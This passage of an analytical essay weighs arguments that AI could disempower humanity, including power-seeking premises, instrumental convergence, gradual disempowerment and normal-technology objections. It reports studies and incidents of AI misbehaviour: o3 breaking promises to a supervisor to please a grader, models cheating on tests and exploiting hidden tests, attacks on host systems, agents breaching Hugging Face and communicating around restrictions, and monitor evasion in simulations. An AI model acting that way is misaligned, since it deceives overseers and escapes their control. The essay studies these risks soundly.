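But multiplying can also make a risk look too high. If each of six estimates is 20% too high, their product is about three times what it should be. A single overall guess is no safer, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Gregory Lewis, in the same discussion, said that good forecasters often split questions into steps because people tend to overestimate dramatic events. People hear of a clash between two countries and think of war, without asking what would have to happen in between.

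As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the two consistent. He also worries that his estimate may be biased, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Nate Soares disagrees about the premises and thinks the estimate is too low. According to the *Alignment Newsletter*, he expects advanced AI much sooner than Carlsmith does and thinks alignment is hard enough that people won't solve it in time.

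### Dung's shorter version

The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a similar argument about the period up to 2100, with four substantive premises. They are that humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it, that humanity will build such AI if it can, that some of this AI will be misaligned if it is built, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The attempt would succeed almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI system "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried.

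Both versions start with feasibility, incentives and the difficulty of alignment, and both then claim that misaligned systems would seek power. Dung's systems have to try to disempower humanity, though, while Carlsmith's might each take a little power and together have that effect. The versions differ most in where they address whether humans could fight back. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise and gives it 40%, whereas Dung builds it into his first premise through the definition of "capable". A reader who thinks that governments would defeat a hostile AI system should therefore reject Dung's first premise and Carlsmith's fifth. Dung also has no premise about catastrophe, since his argument stops at disempowerment.

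Dung concludes that humanity *will* lose its power, which sounds much bolder than a 5% estimate. But he invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises and to treat the result as a lower bound.

### Why different aims could lead to power

Both arguments assume that a wide range of aims would give an AI system reason to seek power. For example, more computing power would help a system that aims to prove theorems, and more money would help one that aims to sell shoes. Both would stop making progress if someone switched them off, and the second would sell fewer shoes if someone retrained it to sell hats. Staying on, keeping their present aims and gaining resources would therefore help both systems. Carlsmith takes a list of such intermediate goals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also includes greater cognitive ability and better technology. The idea that very different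 aims lead to the same intermediate goals is called instrumental convergence.

Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove something like this mathematically, by treating power as the ability to reach many different outcomes. Suppose a system can allow a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we picked its preferences at random, its favourite outcome would be one of those nine 90% of the time. So most possible preferences favour staying on, even though none of them is a preference for survival. The weak point is that developers don't pick preferences at random, so we can't infer from this how often training produces the dangerous ones.

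An experiment at OpenAI showed AI agents learning behaviour of this kind in a simple setting. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb over their walls. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the agents were doing, and the game seems to have been designed to test whether agents would learn to use tools.

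A system can also be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. This is harmful, but the system doesn't hack into extra computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it. Perhaps training will produce many systems like this, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith would welcome that but thinks it may be difficult, because the system would need an accurate picture of how power could help it, yet consistently leave power-seeking out of its plans.

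### Is useful power worth a catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts for the sake of argument that power is useful for many aims, but objects that much more has to be true before humanity is in danger. An agent won't necessarily pursue power that would help it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a modest amount. The argument requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

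Thorstad also thinks "misaligned" is too broad a term. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't disempower anyone. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. Thorstad doesn't think the usual examples show misalignment this severe. They involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Modern language models, by contrast, learn from text on nearly every subject, including morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

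That conversation is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that GPT-4o can give the right answer when asked directly, but not what a system would do in the middle of a long task if training had rewarded it for finishing. The bank example is also weak, because people who wouldn't rob a bank already have roughly the right values, and the dispute is about whether training gives AI systems such values. Most people also have no realistic chance of ruling the world, so their restraint tells us little about how an agent with that chance would behave. Thorstad answers that most people wouldn't want to rule it anyway. That is probably true of people, but it may not be true of AI systems.

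Thorstad asks for a reason to think that a *wide range* of agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, and his fifth counts their combined effects. With millions of copies in use, a rare flaw might be enough. But this reply doesn't defend the third premise, because if dangerous aims are rare, developers may not find it very hard to avoid them. That would lower the overall probability Carlsmith gets by multiplying the probabilities of his premises.

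Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't establish the argument on its own, and he argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't either. The argument must be based on evidence about the aims that training produces.

### Do trained systems have lasting aims?

Perhaps AI systems won't have stable aims at all. The same model may write a poem for one user and repair a database for another, and nothing obvious carries over between them. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking treat AI systems as agents that optimise for a goal, which may not describe them well. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests several reasons why agents with limitless ambitions might never appear. Current methods may naturally produce more limited agents, companies may prefer these because they are easier to predict, and regulation may rule out the rest. (Bales argues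 that AI could still lead to catastrophe without any such agents.)

Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI system sometimes plans in pursuit of a bad objective and that power would help it achieve that objective. He tries not to assume that the system is a perfect optimiser. Developers are also selling agents for increasingly long jobs, and an agent that works on a task for a day has to keep the same aim throughout.

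Still, an agent whose aim ends with its task has no reason to keep power afterwards, so it could disempower humanity only if it did permanent damage during the task or if other agents continued what it had started. The objection therefore weakens the fifth premise more than the fourth. The objection would be much weaker if researchers found that training gives models a general aim that persists from one task to the next.

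### An aim that training can teach

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The study concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching its behaviour.

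The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it couldn't finish its programming task without that tool.

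They ran this test on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. An early copy broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The late copy sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before doing what it believed the grader rewarded. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late copy for a random odd number. A stray note in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

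To check the method, the researchers tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a harmless question of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is good evidence for part of the third premise. Ordinary training for ability gave a model an aim that its developers didn't intend and couldn't have detected from good behaviour alone. The result also counts against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o, because o3 could recognise what its developers wanted and still do something else. But Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, on mostly short programming tasks, before any safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. Pleasing a grader also isn't the same as seeking power. Their definition covers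 both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. They also had to describe the tendency as a property of a model in a given kind of situation rather than a fixed trait, so the objection about lasting aims still partly holds.

### Cheating in finished models

Tests of finished models have had more mixed results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time,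 though AISI says some may have misunderstood the rules.

Cheating doesn't always keep a model off the market, which is part of what the third premise requires. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

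However, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. Developers may therefore be able to train much of this cheating away.

Most cheating has little to do with power. A model that looks up the answer online gains nothing that lasts beyond the test. But some models attacked systems outside the exercise, including the one hosting them. Gaining access because it helps with an aim fits the definition of power-seeking on a tiny scale, and the breach of Hugging Face in July fits it too. The fourth premise requires power-seeking that causes a trillion dollars of damage, and none of these tests comes near that. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes somewhat further, concluding that agents used inside leading AI companies plausibly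 had the ability and the motive to start a small operation without humans knowing.

### Predicting loss of control

In November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether small failures like these predict larger ones. Their paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, draws on theories of crime and argues that an AI system becomes dangerous when it has a bad motive, the ability to act on it and a way round the controls. They used 29 sets of tests to score 13 models on all three factors. They then multiplied the scores instead of adding them, because a system that scores near zero on any one factor should pose little risk, however high its other scores are.

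The 13 models then went through 400 simulated cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. A model could, for example, undermine a rival agent or pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring system missed it. Across the models, the combined score correlated with the failure rate at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

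That correlation is high, but 13 is a small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared scores and failures scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for roughly a third of the variation. The score is better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

Ability alone didn't explain the failures in the study. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, yet GPT-5.2 failed much less often. This is the study's most useful result for Carlsmith's argument. It bears on the third premise and, like the British institute's finding about training, suggests that developers have some control over the outcome. Huang and colleagues also lowered failure rates by fine-tuning models on the weaknesses they had found. However, versions of the Qwen models that reasoned at length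 before answering were more capable and also scored worse on motives. If that holds generally, the methods that make models more useful will also make alignment harder.

The study has less bearing on the fourth and fifth premises. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour, so the failure rates don't show how often a deployed model would meet such a situation. "Loss of control" in a contained simulation is a stand-in for real loss of control, since nobody had to regain control of anything, and the score has been tested only against other tests. The motive score combines power-seeking and self-preservation with curiosity and flattery, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model seeks power.

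### Faster AI research

The argument also depends on how quickly AI systems improve, and they will improve faster if they speed up AI research. It is hard to tell how much this is happening. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up. METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so Anthropic's account is no longer the only one available.

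A large speed-up would mainly support the first premise, because the 2070 deadline would then seem to allow ample time. It would provide no information about the models' goals, so it would not affect the third premise.

Speed may matter most for the fifth premise. Carlsmith gave it 40% partly because he thought that if AI advanced slowly, people could learn from early disasters and stop them from growing. If models improved twice as fast, people would have about half as long to respond before more capable systems arrived.

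## The argument from gradual replacement

Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power. Humanity might also lose its power to systems that never try to take it, if people, companies and governments keep choosing AI over humans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is a serious risk. They use the term to mean that humans gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without AI systems coordinating to seize power. They circulated the paper in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a position-paper version later that year.

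Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human work, consent and participation.
2. AI will be able to replace people in nearly all these roles, and the dependence will then disappear.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep humans involved when AI is cheaper or better.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
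5. By the time people want to reverse these losses, they may no longer have the means.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them to function. Someone can buy a cup of coffee without anyone having to care about their welfare, because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid and the buyer has earned money by doing something useful.

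States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made governments more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse orders.

Culture depends on people too, because customs and beliefs survive only if someone passes them on. Harmful ideologies have spread many times, but one that destroyed its own believers would tend to die out with them. It could outlive them if AI systems were also spreading it.

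The best evidence for this premise comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. They need less from their citizens and often give them less say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and are better examples of people living comfortably without much political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its people's labour, as every country so far has, so the premise hasn't had a full test.

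### A state that lives on automated firms

Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. Companies start replacing their staff with AI, and wages fall as a share of the economy. The government taxes the companies' profits instead and pays every citizen an income. Tax revenue might even rise, and many people might be glad to stop working.

But citizens now depend on government payments, and the government no longer depends on their earnings. It has less to gain from educating them and more to lose from upsetting the automated firms. If AI also does the work of the police and the civil service, fewer officials could refuse an order, and a general strike would stop very little.

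Meanwhile, firms and ministries use AI to produce much of the news, entertainment and advice that people see. Most of it may be good, but the companies that profit from automation can now pay for a lot of persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and voters become more relaxed about giving AI more responsibility. The government then loosens its rules, the automated firms grow, and the state depends on them even more.

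Kulveit and colleagues argue that a citizens' income, meant to solve the economic problem, shifts the burden to the state, which has to stay benevolent just as its reasons for benevolence weaken. Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control leaves the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

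*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the spiral begins in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but it cites a 2014 essay for this, which is too old to establish much about the years since. The spiral could just as well start in the economy, as it does in the example.

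Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In the more extreme outcome, *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome is enough to cause a lasting loss of people's ability to steer society.

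### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

Every AI system in the example could be doing what its user wants. The company's system cuts costs, the ministry's collects taxes and the citizen's entertains its owner. People can lose power in this way without anyone intending to take it from them and without any AI system hiding its aims.

Aligning each system with its user wouldn't help much, because the users' incentives cause the problem. A manager under pressure from competitors asks for lower costs, and an aligned system delivers them. Better alignment might speed up the process, since companies will hand more work to systems they trust. Kulveit and colleagues think people would have to align society as a whole, including its institutions, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.

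### How far replacement would go

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. An AI system that could also make that decision, and could learn any new job as quickly as a person, would leave workers with few other jobs to move to. In a simplified model in the paper, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

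Anyone who expects strong AI has accepted most of this premise. People may still want a human judge, priest or nurse, however good the AI alternative is. Whether enough of them would pay for one depends partly on competition.

As in the production web, a firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Employing people also involves payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. As jobs look less secure, fewer people will train for them, and employers will find it harder to hire humans even if they want to. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries, especially in military matters.

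In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson says he thinks this explains less than it seems to, because competition gives owners a reason to use AI but no reason to give up ownership. A person could let an AI system run a business without any supervision and still collect the profits. This is a good objection to any version of the argument that assumes people who lose their wages will also lose their wealth. The argument then depends on whether ownership, or some other source of power, would last once people no longer worked.

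### Ownership

Davidson expects humans to keep owning nearly everything. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between huge numbers of copies may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, so they couldn't save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to be good at investing, because their own AI systems could do it for them.

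Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to hold a share of everything while the economy is being transformed. His co-author David Duvenaud gave a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit also pointed out that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, which brings back the question of whom the state serves.

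Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. Another participant answered that workers who lose their savings can earn more money, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This shows that people who live on capital have no fallback, but not that anyone would take their capital away. Most people also own very little capital, so even if Davidson is right, ownership would protect only a minority. Davidson accepts that economic power would probably become highly concentrated.

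### Votes

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, relies on politics to prevent disempowerment. Humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax AI-run companies heavily with less harm to the economy than heavy taxes on human work would cause, since AI systems may not cut back their work to have more leisure.

Kulveit doubts that people who keep formal power will keep real power. British ministers govern and collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in either. One commenter objected that British kings lost power through force and the threat of it. Parliament's side executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those two. If AI systems had to threaten people in the same way, the argument would again be about power-seeking. The commenter added that some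 aristocrats gave up privileges because commoners' books had persuaded them, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

Kulveit also poses a dilemma about AI in government. If the systems serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as the president, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. AI officials could instead answer to the law and to several separate bodies, as human officials do. This arrangement would work only if the people in those bodies could still tell when something was wrong.

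### Loyal advisers

People with good AI advisers might be able to tell when they are about to lose control. Davidson imagines truthful, superhuman assistants giving this warning to the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies. Because so few people would need to agree, they could probably reach a deal.

In reply, one of the paper's defenders asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. Users may not choose the most truthful AI either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally end up selling models that flatter users. But the ratings came from people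 chatting about their own lives, who may have wanted to defer. A president who stood to lose everything would have stronger reasons to pay for a truthful AI.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since keeping AI out of government might be a terrible mistake if it were wiser and better motivated than people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* agrees that some versions of this handover could look like a utopia. But they would still count as disempowerment if people couldn't take the decisions back, just as life under a kindly AI guardian would.

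### Misalignment or a small elite

Davidson's main objection is that every convincing version of the story either relies on misaligned AI or ends with a few humans in charge. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power to aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. An AI system that writes misleading headlines for a publisher who wants clicks would count as aligned. If "aligned" instead meant doing what humanity would want after long reflection, aligned AI could hardly disempower anyone against their wishes. Davidson replied that even with alignment in Kulveit's sense, gradual disempowerment would be much less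 worrying than power-seeking.

It is harder to explain how the people at the top would lose their power. The best answer in the discussion came from one of the paper's authors, who suggested that a leader might accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Once some leaders had made that bargain, their rivals would have to match it or lose power sooner. The AI remains obedient throughout this scenario. Davidson thought the leader could instead hand over to an AI system that would go on representing human interests. The author was more worried that safer systems will perform worse, so competition will stop people from using them. That is plausible, but it means that the deployed systems are misaligned, which is part of what Davidson was arguing.

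Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the story, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. To compete in this world, people have to use systems that do a little for their owners and spend over 99% of their effort on worthless projects. People adopt beliefs that justify this and start to treat anyone who warns against it as an enemy. Davidson found the result more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment in the meantime and might well solve it.

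On the paper's own terms, the case that most people would lose influence is much stronger than the case that everyone would. Despite Davidson's objection, gradual replacement could still be harmful, because an institution's need for people also limits the damage when something goes wrong. As one participant observed, even terrible governments have mostly not starved a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed their work. If nobody needed human work, a fairly small flaw in the AI systems running a country could be fatal. Gradual replacement would then make power-seeking AI more dangerous.

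### Whether people would stop it

Davidson expects people to notice gradual disempowerment and respond as it happens, with AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, arguing that the scenario includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements and political conflict. Society slides towards catastrophe in the scenario without much opposition, which is not how people have usually reacted to upheaval.

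Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They propose compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI can own and higher taxes on AI revenue, but expect these measures mostly to delay disempowerment. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička's objection is strongest in the early years, when workers can still strike and governments still need them, and a later backlash would have much less force.

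The last premise needs more support than the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and remain able to change the rules. Evidence that they are delegating more is therefore not evidence that they have lost that ability.

### Measuring human influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out that there is no widely accepted measure of this kind of loss. They propose counting decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. On a committee of five that decides by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions have three members, and there are ten of them. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take three, none is, and the humans can't decide anything without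 an AI vote.

AI can also gain influence without a seat on the committee, by choosing which options its members see. In the model, the process ends when a single smallest coalition decides every question. If that coalition consisted of humans, the result would be power concentration, so its membership matters as much as its size. The method suits committees better than markets or culture, where it is harder to say who decided.

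For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income and, separately, AI's share. They describe labour's share of US GDP as having stayed around 60% for over a century, but recent figures look less stable. According to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, the share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. By another measure, workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

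Much of the decline in labor's share of US income came before today's AI. The Federal Reserve's Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* describes a dispute among economists over how much of the long decline reflects automation rather than weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income. Whatever the cause, the income that workers lose goes mainly to human owners, so the figures so far fit Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth at least as well as they fit gradual disempowerment.

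Sharma and colleagues studied effects on individual users, using AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048%, and signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

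In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people leaving ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish these effects from a loss of influence over society. A person can see the world accurately, act on sound values and still have no say in how the country is run.

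Figures on AI use are easier to collect, and *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers many of them. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that these figures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may be getting more of what they want. The same piece suggests testing whether human overseers are rubber-stamping AI decisions by slipping in some that they ought to reject and counting how many they approve.

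The argument would gain support if overseers regularly failed such tests, if companies that kept real human control went out of business, or if governments that came to depend on automated firms for revenue began to ignore their voters. It would lose support if those governments stayed responsive, or if people took important decisions back from AI and kept them. Most of this evidence would concern ordinary citizens and employees, and couldn't settle the dispute with Davidson, who already expects them to lose influence. Settling it would require finding out whether ministers and chief executives can still recognise and overrule bad recommendations from their own AI systems.

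## Objections to treating disempowerment as the central risk

Someone can believe that AI could disempower humanity without believing that it probably will. Someone could also accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities and still think that governments should deal with other problems first.

### How a less likely risk can come first

A risk's priority depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, whether people could undo it, and how much difference action would make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can pay for only one programme over the next ten years. It could try to prevent either a disaster caused by misuse, from which society would recover in five years, or disempowerment, which is ten times less likely but would be permanent. To keep the total harm finite, the government counts only the first hundred years.

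| | Misuse disaster | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 4% |
| Harm per year | 10 | 20 |
| Years counted | 5 | 100 |
| Total harm if it happens | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 80 |
| Share of the risk the programme removes | 25% | 10% |
| Expected harm prevented | 5 | 8 |

The programme against disempowerment does more good here, even though it removes a smaller share of a less likely risk. This is mostly because disempowerment is irreversible. If people could recover from it in ten years, its expected harm would fall from 80 to 8, and the programme would prevent only 0.8 of that. If the programme removed less than about 6% of the disempowerment risk, the government should spend the money on preventing misuse instead.

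This method would rank even a one-in-a-billion risk first if the harm were large enough. The case for putting disempowerment first therefore requires a probability that isn't negligible and an action that would plausibly reduce it. The objections mostly dispute one or more of the numbers in the table.

### Misuse is nearer and better documented

Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for some harms of this kind, whereas the evidence on risks from future abilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. A government that followed this evidence would address misuse first.

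But the amount of evidence for a risk doesn't measure how large the risk is. A disaster that can happen only once leaves no record beforehand, unlike small harms that happen often. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

The worst kinds of misuse, like disempowerment, are poorly documented. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. They acted on a possibility, as people who worry about disempowerment want governments to do.

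The evidence has also changed since Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting it in December 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. Misuse is still much better documented, but loss of control has now also been documented outside the laboratory.

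### The danger lies with the users

Many people think of AI as a tool and worry about the people who use it. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people to use AI to oppress and kill one another. He doubts that AI would exterminate humanity of its own accord, because any system powerful enough to do so would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. If he is wrong, he thinks people could fight back with the help of equally powerful AI systems on our side.

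But intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, as Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 showed. An AI system could also value humanity's existence without letting humans decide anything, as the kindly guardian does. Franzen's defence requires people to have built powerful systems that are reliably on their side, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say that AI is a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". This view is more persuasive as a goal than as a description. Keeping AI under human control takes work, much of which people worried about disempowerment also recommend.

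### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society through the same slow process as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies despite their importance. Someone invents a method, others turn it into products, and then people and organisations gradually adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Because each stage can only move so fast, they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They expect people to stay in control in the meantime, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

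They argue that if AI is a normal technology, institutions have time to adapt, and governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. In that case, drastic measures to restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would make things much worse, for instance by increasing inequality.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified their view. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In September, he and Kapoor admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such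 as cybersecurity.

The admission about development and testing is important for disempowerment because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not restrain an agent that a company is still testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first. The normal-technology view is therefore a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment, which requires people to adopt AI throughout the economy and the state, than to power-seeking by systems inside a laboratory.

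Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They also favour investing in control, which means limiting and monitoring what agents can do, over investing in alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, although controlling more capable agents will take further research. This approach is sensible, but defences against specific dangers protect people only from the dangers somebody thought of. A capable system might find another route, such as recruiting human allies. Good control methods also help little if companies don't use them.

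The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to the 2025 essay, disputing, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits on progress, and that control without alignment is enough. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) is more sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern only speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that AI's effects will arrive later and less evenly than enthusiasts expect, but don't show that the direction of change will be different. Williams adds that sceptics have often underestimated AI. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

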